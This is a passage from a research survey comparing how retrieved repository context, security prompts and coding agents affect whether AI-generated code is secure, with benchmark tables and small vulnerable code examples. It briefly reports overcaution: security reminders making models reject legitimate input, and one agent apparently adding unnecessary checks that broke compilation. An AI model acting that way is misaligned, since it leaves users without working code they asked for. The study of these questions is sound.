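CodeGuarder did better on memory safety, where advice such as checking a length before copying applies to almost any program. Source-sink slicing did better on injection and especially on access control, where it raised the number of secure completions from about 9 to about 42 out of 450. Access-control tasks are few, so they account for only 1.3 points of its overall gain of 5.5, compared with 2.3 for injection and 1.7 for memory safety.

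Slicing may also work less well for some memory-safety tasks. In `read_name`, the dangerous copy belongs in the missing code, so an analyser that looks for a sink after the gap would miss it.

CodeGuarder and source-sink slicing seem to have complementary strengths, but Yu and colleagues didn't test them together. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge source, because the two methods search differently and CodeGuarder's contexts are nearly twice as long.

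### A conflicting result from Java

*RealSec-bench* also includes a retriever that follows data flow, but it did no better there than plain text matching. The benchmark has 105 tasks from 30 Java projects, covering 19 types of weakness. Its builders scanned popular projects with CodeQL and kept functions that had a confirmed flaw and were run by at least one unit test. A model must write the whole function from a neutral description. CodeQL then checks the result, and a panel of language models reviews its alerts to remove false alarms.

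Five models attempted each task without retrieved code and with each of three retrievers: BM25, the dense retriever RLCoder, and a CodeQL-based retriever that returns the functions on the vulnerability's path. Each cell below gives the number of tasks, out of 105, for which the code worked, then the number for which it also passed the security check.

| Model | None | BM25 | Dense | Data flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
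| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 / 5 | 21 / 6 | 21 / 8 | 18 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 / 4 | 19 / 6 | 20 / 5 | 13 / 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 / 6 | 16 / 8 | 16 / 7 | 12 / 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 / 6 | 20 / 6 | 17 / 4 | 17 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14 / 6 | 24 / 7 | 20 / 5 | 15 / 5 |
| Total out of 525 | 68 / 27 | 100 / 33 | 94 / 29 | 75 / 25 |

The totals correspond to secure pass rates of 5.1%, 6.3%, 5.5% and 4.8%. If we count every completion that passed the security check, whether or not it worked, the totals are 33, 35, 31 and 33.

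The paper concludes that retrieval improves correctness but does almost nothing for security, and that data-flow retrieval often does worse than text matching (BM25). The second conclusion is well supported for working code, where BM25 beat data flow with all five models. For secure code, data-flow retrieval led to two fewer secure completions out of 525 than no retrieval, and eight fewer than BM25. These differences are small enough to be compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, so they conflict with the CASE-BENCH result less than the paper's wording suggests.

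Still, there was no sign of the improvement that Yu and colleagues found. Several differences between the studies could account for this.

*RealSec-bench* suggests that the vulnerability path leaves out helper functions and class definitions that a model needs to write valid code. The counts are consistent with this, since 100 completions worked with BM25 and 75 with data flow. One third of the working completions were secure in each case (33 and 25), so BM25's lead comes entirely from its larger number of working completions. In CASE-BENCH, the model always had the complete target file, which would have supplied many of these definitions, whereas the baseline prompt for the Java tasks contained only a description of the function and an example from another task.

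The vulnerability path failed to raise the share of working code that was secure, and lost functional context doesn't explain why. The path probably contained no guards for the model to copy. CodeQL reports a flaw when it finds a path without a guard that it recognises, so the functions on that path are unlikely to contain one. Yu and colleagues' method collected guards along with the path, and most of its benefit disappeared when they deleted those guards.

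How much repository context helps depends partly on the type of flaw. Log injection accounts for 56.2% of the Java tasks. An attacker can forge log entries by putting line breaks in text that the program records. Generic code can usually remove the line breaks, so knowledge of the project adds little. In CASE-BENCH, source-sink slicing gained only 1.8 points on tasks of that kind. The untrusted value also reaches the log or other sink directly in 35.2% of the Java tasks, leaving few intermediate steps for a retriever to fetch.

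All the Java experiments used a 4,096-token window, though the models could handle much more. A source-sink slice in CASE-BENCH averages about 4,100 tokens by itself, so the window could have cut off long paths, which have up to 34 steps. This might have reduced the benefit of data flow, but it can't by itself explain the ranking, because BM25 had the same limit and produced more working code.

CASE-BENCH judges the security of completions with exploits, while the Java benchmark uses static analysis and language models. The choice of method can change which retriever looks best. When Yu and colleagues judged their own completions by static analysis, the ranking favoured CodeGuarder and ProCC-Multi, an ordinary retriever. But in the Java study, CodeQL found the flaws, selected the data-flow context and performed the first security check, which, if anything, should have helped the data-flow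 retriever.

Lost functional context is the explanation with the most direct support, and missing guards are the most plausible reason why security did not improve. A fair test would run both data-flow methods on the same tasks and include the target file in every prompt.

### Asking for secure code

It's much cheaper to tell a model to write secure code than to search a repository for safeguards. For the first version of SecRepoBench, Dilgren and colleagues compared three instructions with a prompt that didn't mention security. They gave ten models the real C and C++ tasks, with functions from BM25, as well as a set of self-contained tasks from *SECODEPLT*. The table shows the average change in the secure pass rate, in points:

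| Instruction | SecRepoBench | Self-contained tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder to write secure code | +0.4 | +4.9 |
| Reminder about specific types of weakness | −0.3 | +4.4 |
| Security policy, a stronger hint about how to write the code securely | +1.6 | +19.0 |

The difference between self-contained tasks and SecRepoBench is largest for the security policy. With the policy, Llama 3.1 70B gained 36.7 points on self-contained tasks but only 1.6 on SecRepoBench. GPT-4o had the largest gain on SecRepoBench, at 4.1 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.6 points there.

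In a self-contained task, a model that knows what to guard against usually has everything it needs to write the check. In a large C project, it may also need a limit or a function that isn't in the prompt. But many of the SecRepoBench completions didn't compile, and a security hint can't make those secure unless it also helps them work. The two sets of tasks differ in both difficulty and context, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

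Reminders can also make models overcautious. In CASE-BENCH, the security reminder raised the secure pass rate by 1.3 points but lowered the functional pass rate by 1.8 points because some completions rejected legitimate input. The Java study had mixed results with five general guidelines, such as validating all input and using standard cryptography. Secure completions rose from 6 to 9 for GPT-4.1 and from 4 to 7 for DeepSeek-V3, but fell from 5 to 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose working completions also fell from 17 to 10. Across all five models, the guidelines increased the secure total from 27 to 30, but combining them with retrieved code reduced it to 23.

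### The amendment permission in OpenEMR

The differences between these approaches are easiest to see in CVE-2022-2732. A secure completion has to stop the request before it changes anything:

```php
if (!AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment')) {
    /* show an "unauthorized" page */
    exit;
}
```

Two things can mislead a model here: the target file's own check of a different permission, `'trans'`, and the neighbouring pages with no check at all. With each context, six models wrote the missing code three times, for 18 completions:

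| Added to the target file | Secure completions out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Ordinary retrievers | at most 3 |
| CodeGuarder | 1 |
| Source-sink slice | 6 |
| Reference context | 12 |

Ordinary retrievers tended to select the neighbouring pages, which had no permission check, and models copied the omission. ClaudeCode-Ret found `demographics.php` but placed it after those pages, and 3 of the 18 completions were secure. CodeGuarder supplied sound general advice but didn't identify the right permission, so the completions checked only for a login or required administrator rights.

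The source-sink slice contained the right check, yet 12 of the 18 completions were still not secure. Even with the reference context, four completions checked the permission only after the program had processed the request. In simplified form, with an invented function name:

```php
save_amendment($_POST);      /* the record has changed */
if (!AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment')) {
    exit;                    /* too late */
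}
```

The unauthorised user may see an error page, but the medical record has already changed. A legitimate user would notice nothing wrong, so the functional tests pass.

Yu and colleagues picked this task because the conditions differed more on it than on any other access-control task. The example shows how the methods can succeed or fail, but it exaggerates the typical difference between them. Each condition had only 18 completions, so the difference between 3 and 6 could also be due to chance.

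### When the model has the safeguard and still fails

To see whether such mistakes were common, Yu and colleagues used a program to label all 21,945 correct but exploitable completions from their main experiment. The program used static analysis to detect equivalent checks. It labelled a completion "imitated", for example, only if its structural similarity to an insecure exemplar in the context was at least 0.7. The next table shows how many completions per 100 generated received each label. A completion can have more than one label.

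| Label | Meaning | Ordinary retrieval | Security-aware retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The context lacks a safeguard that the task needs | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Unused | A safeguard is in the context, but the model neither calls nor copies it | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| Misused | The model calls the safeguard, but the exploit still works | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Imitated | The code resembles an insecure exemplar in the context | 9.0 | 3.8 |
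| Knowledge | Generic code would be enough, but the model omits it | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Other | For example, a partial fix or a defence against the wrong attack | 2.7 | 3.4 |

CodeGuarder and source-sink slicing, the two security-aware methods, reduced missing safeguards from 20.6 to 12.3 per 100 completions. They also reduced imitation of insecure code from 9.0 to 3.8, so part of their benefit may come from leaving such code out of the context. But unused and misused safeguards together rose from 10.7 to 21.3, so the overall rate of correct but exploitable code fell only from 44.9 to 42.6 per 100.

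Some of this increase is expected, because a model can't ignore or misuse a safeguard that isn't in its context. The increase means that finding the right code often wasn't enough, not that security-aware context made models worse at using safeguards. When Yu and colleagues compared the same model on the same task, the most common label changed from "missing" to "unused" or "misused" in 29% of cases and in the opposite direction in 5%, so a different mix of tasks doesn't explain the shift.

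The individual labels are less reliable than the exploit results. In a sample of 200 completions that two researchers also labelled by hand, "missing" was right 94% of the time and "imitated" 72%. The labels also record only what was present and don't establish what caused the failure, since a completion can resemble an insecure exemplar just because both omit the same check.

Some failures involve code outside the missing region. In 51 tasks, the developers' fix also changed other files, which Yu and colleagues left in their vulnerable state. In 14% of the correct but exploitable completions for these tasks, the model protected its own code but used a value that an unrepaired function elsewhere hadn't checked. The tasks were still solvable, since the developers' version of the missing region withstood the exploit without the other changes, but the model had to treat a value from the project's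 own code as untrusted.

Yu and colleagues suggest that tools check whether a retrieved safeguard protects the untrusted value after the model has written the code, but they didn't build or test such a check. For OpenEMR, it would have to detect that the permission test comes after the record has changed.

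## Agents that can read the whole repository

A coding agent chooses its own context and can open any file in the repository, including those that contain safeguards. But the model inside the agent works only from text that its tools have returned, so the relevant lines of a file may never enter the model's input, even if the agent had access to that file throughout the session.

In OpenEMR, for example, a search for `amendment` would return the permission check in `demographics.php`. It would also return lines from the pages that list and print amendments without any check. The agent would have to pick out the permission check and recognise that its rule applies to the page it is writing. If the agent searched only for the names of the form's fields, it might never see the check.

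### What agents saw in CASE-BENCH

Yu and colleagues recorded everything that agents' tools returned during the CASE-BENCH tasks. They tested SWE-agent, an open-source research system, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of these three combinations attempted every task three times:

145 tasks × 3 agents × 3 runs = 1,305 runs

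The agents could read and run the whole project but could edit only the masked region. They had no internet access and a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task. The table compares the agents with the ordinary retriever that gave the same model its highest secure pass rate.

| Model and method | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Safeguard seen (%) | Repository tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
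| Sonnet 4.5, ClaudeCode-Ret | 66.9 | 17.9 | 22 | 7,200 | $0.09 |
| Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent | 69.7 | 16.6 | 29 | 141,000 | $1.08 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 74.0 | 18.4 | 36 | 204,000 | $1.41 |
| GPT-5.4, ReACC-Hybrid | 68.3 | 17.0 | 19 | 7,800 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-agent | 71.0 | 16.1 | 27 | 127,000 | $0.91 |

The agents raised the functional pass rate by 2.7 to 7.1 points, but the secure pass rate changed by only −1.3 to +0.5 points. Nearly all the extra working code was therefore exploitable. With Claude Code, the correct-but-exploitable rate rose from 49.0% to 55.6%.

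This comparison favors the retrievers, because Yu and colleagues picked the best of eleven for each model after seeing the results. Luck probably raised the chosen retrievers' scores a little. An agent that only matches those scores may still be better than a retriever chosen in advance, though the agent costs 12 to 18 times as much.

The agents saw 16 to 26 times as many repository tokens as an 8,000-token context holds, yet they saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. The retrievers supplied it 7 to 14 percentage points less often. On the 74 tasks whose repositories contain an insecure exemplar, the agents saw one in 43% to 51% of runs.

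Missing the safeguard didn't always matter, since the description and target file were enough for 38 of the tasks. The figures may overstate what was in the model's input when it wrote the code, because the token counts add up everything the agent saw during a run, and Yu and colleagues didn't track whether a safeguard was still in the input at the final edit.

### What the agents searched for

The agents' searches help explain why they read so much but found so few safeguards. They named something functional, such as a file format, in 71% of searches and a security concept in only 9%.

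An automatic classifier produced these figures. It treated function and class names as functional unless they contained a security term, so it would count a search for a project's validator as functional if the validator's name lacked such a term. But when Yu and colleagues counted every search with a security purpose, whatever its wording, the share rose only to 13%.

Ordinary retrievers have the same weakness. An agent can change its query after each result, but these agents rarely did so to look for security rules. The task description never mentioned security, so they had no reason to.

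### Seeing a safeguard and using it

The final code was secure more often in runs where the agent saw a safeguard, especially if the agent also used it. The shares of runs below are estimates based on the published percentages.

| What happened in the run | Share of runs (%) | Secure pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw a safeguard and used it | 18 | 34.5 |
| The agent saw a safeguard but didn't use it | 13 | 15.8 |
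| The agent never saw a safeguard | 69 | 12.7 |

Taken together, the runs in which the agent saw a safeguard had a secure pass rate of

0.59 × 34.5 + 0.41 × 15.8 ≈ 26.8%

or about twice the rate of the other runs. This is an association, because the agents themselves determined what they saw. A safeguard in a neighbouring function is easy to find, and the task may also be easier to solve securely. An agent that happens to consider security during a run may both search for safeguards and add sensible checks from general knowledge, in which case the safeguard itself might contribute little.

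The 34.5% figure needs particular caution because an agent counts as having used a safeguard only if its code calls or reproduces it. The first row therefore includes only runs that had already gone partly right. The comparison between 26.8% and 12.7% avoids this problem.

Yu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model, in which the odds of a secure result were 2.4 times as high when the agent saw the safeguard. This association doesn't come only from runs where the agent found the safeguard after writing its code, for instance while checking it. In 81% of the runs with a safeguard, the agent saw it before its first edit, and counting only those sightings still gave odds 2.1 times as high. The limits on steps and cost don't explain the results either. Between 5% and 11% of runs reached one of them, and leaving those runs out changed the secure pass rates by at most 0.7 percentage points.

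Yu and colleagues' controlled prompts provide better evidence for a causal effect. Adding the hand-marked safeguards and attack path to the target file raised the secure pass rate from 12.6% to 24.8%, a gap similar in size to the one between the agents' runs. The models and procedures differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it does make it more plausible that seeing the safeguard helped.

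Agents that saw an insecure exemplar wrote correct but exploitable code in 61.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for agents that didn't. This difference of 13.2 points looks too large to be entirely causal, since it is about twice the effect of inserting one exemplar into a fixed prompt. Some agents may have seen several insecure exemplars, or the tasks with easily found exemplars may be harder to solve securely.

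### Larger gains in SecRepoBench

Agents did much better than models alone in the current version of SecRepoBench. Shen and colleagues tested seven models in 15 combinations with Claude Code and two open-source agents, OpenHands and Aider. They compared each combination with the same model without an agent, given the function to complete and five other functions selected by BM25. All 15 combinations had a higher secure pass rate than the model alone, by an average of 13.7 points, and the functional pass rate rose by 18.3 points. OpenHands with OpenAI's o3 had the highest secure pass rate, 53.5%.

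The difference between the two gains means that the correct-but-exploitable rate also rose, by 4.6 points. Three quarters of the extra working code was secure, whereas in CASE-BENCH almost none of it was. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Setup | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Correct but exploitable (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
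| GPT-5 alone | 54.1 | 39.3 | 14.8 | 73 |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 79.6 | 51.3 | 28.3 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.2 | 31.1 | 21.1 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code | 74.5 | 50.3 | 24.2 | 68 |

The last column is the secure pass rate divided by the functional pass rate. For GPT-5 alone, it is 39.3 / 54.1, or about 73%. With OpenHands, GPT-5 solved many more tasks securely, but the number of completions that worked and were exploitable also rose, from about 47 to 90 out of 318. If a developer had accepted all code that passed the tests, a larger share of the accepted code would have been vulnerable. With Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploitable completions rose only from about 67 to 77, and a larger share of its working code was secure.

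Across all 15 combinations, 67% of the working code was secure, compared with 64% for the models alone. This share rose in eleven combinations and fell in four, all four of which used OpenHands, and some of the changes were under one percentage point. Shen and colleagues conclude that agents improve correctness more than security. That conclusion fits GPT-5 with OpenHands well, but it fits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code less well.

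A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that an agent made any particular completion less safe. The tasks that GPT-5 solved only with an agent were probably harder than those it solved without one, and their security requirements may have been harder to meet too.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

Much of the difference comes from how often working code is secure in the first place. In SecRepoBench, 64% of the working code from models alone withstood the exploit. If the additional working code had been equally secure, the secure pass rate would have risen by

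18.3 × 0.64 ≈ 11.7 points

which is most of the observed 13.7. In CASE-BENCH, only 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's working code was secure with the best retriever. By the same calculation, Claude Code's gain of 7.1 points in working code should have added

7.1 × 0.27 ≈ 1.9 points

to the secure pass rate. The observed gain was 0.5, and a study of this size can't reliably tell the two apart. Both results are thus close to what would happen if agents made more code work without making working code any safer.

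The two benchmarks have different starting points partly because they test different types of weakness. SecRepoBench covers C and C++ bugs that crash a program, many of which need only a generic check on a length or an index. CASE-BENCH covers more languages and other types of flaw, including access control, where a secure completion almost always depends on a project-specific rule.

The agents in SecRepoBench also had more to gain from reading the repository. Without an agent, models in that benchmark saw the target function and five others, while every CASE-BENCH prompt already contained the complete target file plus selected code. This difference may matter little, though, because in SecRepoBench's first version the whole file was no better on average than five retrieved functions.

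The chance to compile code and correct mistakes probably mattered more. A model working alone can't compile its code to find out that it used a C structure field that doesn't exist, whereas an agent can build the project and read the error message. The agents in CASE-BENCH could also run the project, but they had less broken code to repair because their models already had functional pass rates of 67% to 68% with retrieved context, compared with an average of 48% for the models alone in SecRepoBench.

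Neither study can separate these benefits from those of reading the repository. Shen and colleagues limited each model working without an agent to one answer of 3,072 tokens, not counting its reasoning, while agents could take many steps. A fairer test of access would give two agents the same tools and budget but let only one open files other than the target.

### Errors that access didn't prevent

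OpenHands with o3, the best combination in SecRepoBench, still wrote code that didn't compile in 27 of the 318 tasks. Most often, the agent had invented a variable, a structure field or a macro. The next most common problem was a call to a function that the build couldn't link. The agent could have looked up these names or found the errors by building the project.

When the agent's code worked but was exploitable, the most common reason was a missing check, and the second most common was an ineffective one. In the hunspell task, o3 on its own didn't check that a position was inside the word before reading the character there. The agent made the same mistake, although it had access to the code that did the indexing. Any program needs this check, so the agent made the mistake because it overlooked the danger, not because it lacked information about the project.

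Repository access also does little for a model that can't operate the tools. GPT-4.1 repeatedly misused OpenHands' editing tool and got stuck in loops until the session ended. Its secure pass rate rose by only 1.6 points.

Unlike most agents, Aider with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more in secure pass rate (14.5 points) than in functional pass rate (4.4 points). Shen and colleagues read its logs and found it had considered dangers such as uninitialised memory and reads past the end of an array. Because 21% of its completions didn't compile, they suspect it was overcautious and added unnecessary checks and changes.

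### Whole features and several files

In two other benchmarks, agents write larger changes with full access to the repository. Neither has a restricted-access version, so they can't measure how much full access helps, but their results show how agents fail even with it.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from Python projects. In each task, an agent must reimplement a feature that was removed from the repository and that developers had once implemented insecurely. The developers' secure version changes 175 lines on average. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest functional pass rate, 57.0%, but its secure pass rate was 11.8%, even though the prompt included an instruction to follow good security practice.

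This agent did worse when the developers' version touched several files:

| Files changed by developers | Tasks | Working solutions | Secure solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 130 | 87 | 20 |
| Two | 23 | 9 | 1 |
| More than two | 33 | 10 | 1 |

The drop in working solutions is clear, but the lower rows have too few of them to tell whether working code was also less secure. Changes to several files are probably longer and harder in other ways, so the results don't isolate the difficulty of reading across files.

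One SusVibes task comes from `aiohttp_session`, a library that keeps users logged in to web applications. The agent had to restore a saved session, including its creation time and maximum age. A secure version discards a session that is too old. In simplified form:

```python
if max_age is not None and now - created > max_age:
    session_data = None      # expired: start an empty session
```

SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code that stored a session's maximum age and read its creation time but never compared them. An attacker with a months-old copy of someone's session cookie could therefore still use it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the agent had to study the surrounding code to understand that loading the saved data would restore the user's login.

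Reading too much at once can also prevent an agent from finishing. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 105 C and C++ tasks, each starting from the version of a project just before its developers introduced a vulnerability. In a task from HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, Aider with Claude Sonnet 4.5 interpreted the request correctly and drafted a change. Aider then automatically attached 13 files mentioned in the conversation, which increased the input from about 80,000 to 180,000 tokens, close to the model's limit of 200,000. The session ended with no edit to the code.

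SWE-agent and OpenHands used the same model but opened files gradually, and both produced correct and secure solutions. Averaged over the models tested, the secure pass rate was 6.7% for Aider, 14.3% for SWE-agent and 13.9% for OpenHands. Aider often returned empty results, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to loading too many files at once. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 23.8%.

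### Models from the second half of 2026

The newest models in the agent comparisons are GPT-5.4 in CASE-BENCH and Gemini 3 Pro in SecRepoBench, both released before the second half of 2026. Endor Labs, a security company, has tested more recent models on SusVibes tasks, again with an instruction to follow good security practice. Compagna (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*; Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

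| Agent and model | Functional pass rate (%) | Secure pass rate (%) | Secure share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 30 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 44 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 36.9 | 42 |

The scores exclude solutions that an agent copied from the project's history or the web, or recalled from training. They aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because the company uses a slightly different set of tasks and its own scoring rules.

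Newer models' working code seems safer. In March 2026, Endor Labs recorded a functional pass rate of 84.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, close to Fable 5.1's, but a secure pass rate of only 11.2%. Since all these agents had access to the repository, the improvement must come from something other than access, such as better choices about what to read, more knowledge of security, or differences between the agent programs.

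Agents that used more tokens or made more tool calls did not consistently score higher. GPT-6 Astra used 1.6 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of them input, and scored much higher. But Opus 5 averaged 75 tool calls per task and scored lower than Fable 5.1, which averaged 42.

The controlled evidence on how newer agents respond to what they read comes from tests by Sun and colleagues, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those agents still wrote less secure code when similar code in the repository lacked its security check.

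A task from Home Assistant, a home-automation program, shows how reading the repository can lead to a secure solution. The agent had to make the program's error log available at a web address. The original developers had served the log as a static file, which let anyone on the network read it without logging in. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Code with Fable 5.1 spent 38 turns reading code, including the code for authentication and static files, before it changed anything. At turn 24 it concluded that static files bypass the login check, and it later wrote a page that requires a login. No other combination of agent and model on the company's leaderboard had solved this task securely.

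## How the test and the rate chosen change the answer

In SecRepoBench, OpenHands raised GPT-5's secure pass rate but also the share of its working code that was exploitable. The same runs can therefore support the claim that the agent made the code safer or less safe, depending on which rate is reported. Studies of context have this problem too, and they also differ in how they decide that code is exploitable.

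### Exploitable code as a share of what?

With only the target file as context, about 78% of the working CASE-BENCH completions were exploitable (44.3 / 56.9). The next table compares this share with two rates that Yu and colleagues calculate over all completions.

| Added to the target file | Exploitable, of all completions (%) | Exploitable, of working completions (%) | Secure, of all completions (%) |
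|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.3 | 78 | 12.6 |
| Repository excerpt, about 118,000 tokens | 48.8 | 80 | 12.1 |
| RepoBench-R | 40.3 | 77 | 11.8 |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | 47.5 | 74 | 16.3 |
| Source-sink slice | 43.1 | 70 | 18.1 |
| Reference context | 37.5 | 60 | 24.8 |

In every column, the reference context does better than the target file alone and the long excerpt does slightly worse. With ClaudeCode-Ret, exploitable code became more common among all completions but less common among working ones. RepoBench-R has the second-lowest exploitable rate of the 19 contexts, but only because more of its code was broken. It produced fewer secure completions than the target file alone.

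Which column to use depends on what happens to code that fails its tests. If a developer securely fills in the failures by hand, then across 1,000 gaps like those in CASE-BENCH, ClaudeCode-Ret leaves about 475 exploitable pieces of code and the target file alone leaves 443. If a tool instead retries until the tests pass, the numbers are roughly 745 and 779, which makes ClaudeCode-Ret the safer choice. The retry figures are only approximate because retrying would give more weight to tasks that rarely succeed.

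Some papers measure the security of code without checking whether it works, which can be misleading. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a training method that steers a small model, CodeGen, towards secure code. The method raised the secure share of programs that compiled from about 54% to 72%. When the code also had to work, the gain shrank to three points, from 26% to 29%, because the method had made the model worse at programming.

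Shen and colleagues still report such a rate next to the secure pass rate. Adding OpenHands raised it by only 4.7 points for GPT-5, from 61.3% to 66.0%, while the secure pass rate rose by 12.0 points. The increase was smaller because the first rate also counts code that withstood the exploit but failed the functional tests, and GPT-5 on its own had written a lot of such code.

Even a rate restricted to working code depends on how it scores tasks where no completion works. *SEEK* (2026) and *DeepGuard* (2026), which both present methods for generating secure code, calculate the secure share of working code for each task and assign zero when nothing works. On tasks where nothing worked before, extra context can therefore raise the score but cannot lower it. Suppose one task has four working completions, two of them secure, and another has none, so the average is 25%. If extra context produces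 one working completion for the second task, the average stays at 25% if that completion is exploitable and rises to 75% if it is secure.

### Context changes which code works

*DeepGuard* describes the conditional rate as a way to isolate a model's security knowledge from its general ability. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025), which varies the quality of prompts, likewise excludes code that doesn't work so as not to confuse security defects with functional ones. But if context makes difficult tasks work that used to fail, the two groups of working code contain different tasks. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of working completions, then the number of those that are exploitable:

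| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| 100 completions of easy tasks | 80 / 40 (50%) | 80 / 36 (45%) |
| 100 completions of hard tasks | 10 / 9 (90%) | 60 / 48 (80%) |
| Total | 90 / 49 (54%) | 140 / 84 (60%) |

With context, a smaller share of the working code was exploitable on both kinds of task. The share across all tasks still rose, because much more of the working code came from hard tasks, where it was more often exploitable.

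The CASE-BENCH totals allow a rough check on how much this could matter. Assume that added context never breaks a completion that would have worked without it. With the source-sink slice, 61.2% of completions worked, so 56.9 points would have worked anyway and 4.3 points are new. If all the new code was exploitable, the exploitable share of the other code was

(43.1 − 4.3) / 56.9 ≈ 68%

and if all the new code was secure, it was 43.1 / 56.9, or about 76%. The same calculation gives these ranges:

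| Added to the target file | Exploitable share of code that would have worked anyway |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| Repository excerpt | 79–86% |
| ClaudeCode-Ret | 71–83% |
| Source-sink slice | 68–76% |
| Reference context | 56–66% |

Even under the least favourable assumption about the new code, the reference context still makes code safer. The source-sink slice does too, but only by two points. The totals don't show whether ClaudeCode-Ret made code safer or only changed which code worked. The ranges leave out sampling error, and they would be wider if context sometimes breaks working code, as it probably does. Comparing outcomes task by task would narrow them.

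### Static analysis against exploits

Yu and colleagues tested all 28,984 working completions from their main experiment both with exploits and with CodeQL and Joern queries for the relevant type of weakness. They counted a static-analysis alarm only if the suspicious path passed through code the model had written.

| | Exploit failed | Exploit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No static alarm | 5,138 | 8,778 |
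| Static alarm | 1,901 | 13,167 |

Static analysis and the exploits disagreed on 36.8% of the completions. Random verdicts with the same totals would have disagreed on about 49%, so the agreement is better than chance but poor. Static analysis missed 40% of the code that the exploits broke and flagged 27% of the code that withstood them. By static analysis, 48% of the working code was secure, compared with 24% by the exploits.

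The same queries did better on the original projects, where they missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the fixed ones. Code written by a model may therefore be harder to judge than the code for which people designed the queries. Off-by-one errors are one of the kinds that static analysis missed. A version of `read_name` could contain this check:

```c
if (len > out_size) return -1;   /* should be >= */
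```

If the destination holds 64 bytes, a 64-byte name passes the check, and the terminating zero byte is written just past the end of the buffer. An analyser that only looks for a comparison before the copy would find the check and miss the overflow.

Other comparisons show the same pattern. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) report that CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of an early set of Copilot suggestions, while manual inspection found it in 74%. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) uses the term "static-pass dynamic-fail" for code that passes two static tools but that a running exploit then breaks.

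A tool can estimate the overall share of secure code accurately while misclassifying many individual samples. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, checked 1,080 samples by hand and found 61% secure. The static tool Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but its classifications matched the human ones on only 65% of samples because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out in the total. In a study of context, these errors might cancel out for one retriever but not for another.

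In CASE-BENCH, the choice of test changed which retrievers looked best. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For the 13 retrieval methods it was 0.56. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so this corresponds to about 61 pairs in the same order and 17 in the opposite order:

(61 − 17) / 78 ≈ 0.56

Ranking the methods by functional instead of secure pass rate had a similar effect, with a tau of 0.48. Some of the reversals mean little because several methods are within a point of each other. But Yu and colleagues argue that static analysis also favours methods whose code merely contains defensive patterns. That is a particular danger when an experiment shows models more checks to copy.

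### A panel of model judges

*RealSec-bench* uses static analysis and tries to remove its false alarms. CodeQL scans each completion, and those that raise no alarm count as secure. For the rest, several language models read the alarm and the code, and each gives a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (vulnerable). A final judge sees their reasoning, the path of the untrusted data and the surrounding code, and can overrule them.

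The benchmark's builders tested the procedure on 89 alarms that they had reviewed by hand, of which only 44.9% were real. After three models voted on which alarms to keep, 63.0% of the remaining alarms were real, but the vote had dismissed 15% of the real ones. With the final judge added, 81.7% of the remaining alarms were real, and the procedure dismissed only 2% of the real ones.

These figures don't quite fit together. If 44.9% of 89 alarms were real, then 40 were real and 49 were false. The reported 77.6% cut in false alarms leaves 11, and with 39 real alarms kept, the precision would be 39 / 50, or 78%. Either precision is a large improvement on 44.9%, though with so few alarms it could easily be ten points off.

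The judges never look at code that CodeQL has cleared, so they can't correct its misses. The 98% refers only to vulnerabilities that CodeQL had already flagged. In CASE-BENCH, even if perfect judges had removed all 1,901 alarms on code that withstood the exploit, 8,778 exploited completions would still have been marked as secure. The disagreement between CodeQL and the exploit tests would have fallen only from 36.8% to 30.3%. The Java benchmark uses other queries and covers other weaknesses, so its miss rate may be lower, but its builders didn't measure it. Small errors could change its comparison of retrievers, because data-flow retrieval and no retrieval differed by only two secure completions out of 525.

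### What a failed exploit leaves open

A failed exploit proves much less than a successful one. The 5,000-byte name used to attack `read_name` would fail against the faulty `>` check, because that check rejects very long names, but a 64-byte name would succeed.

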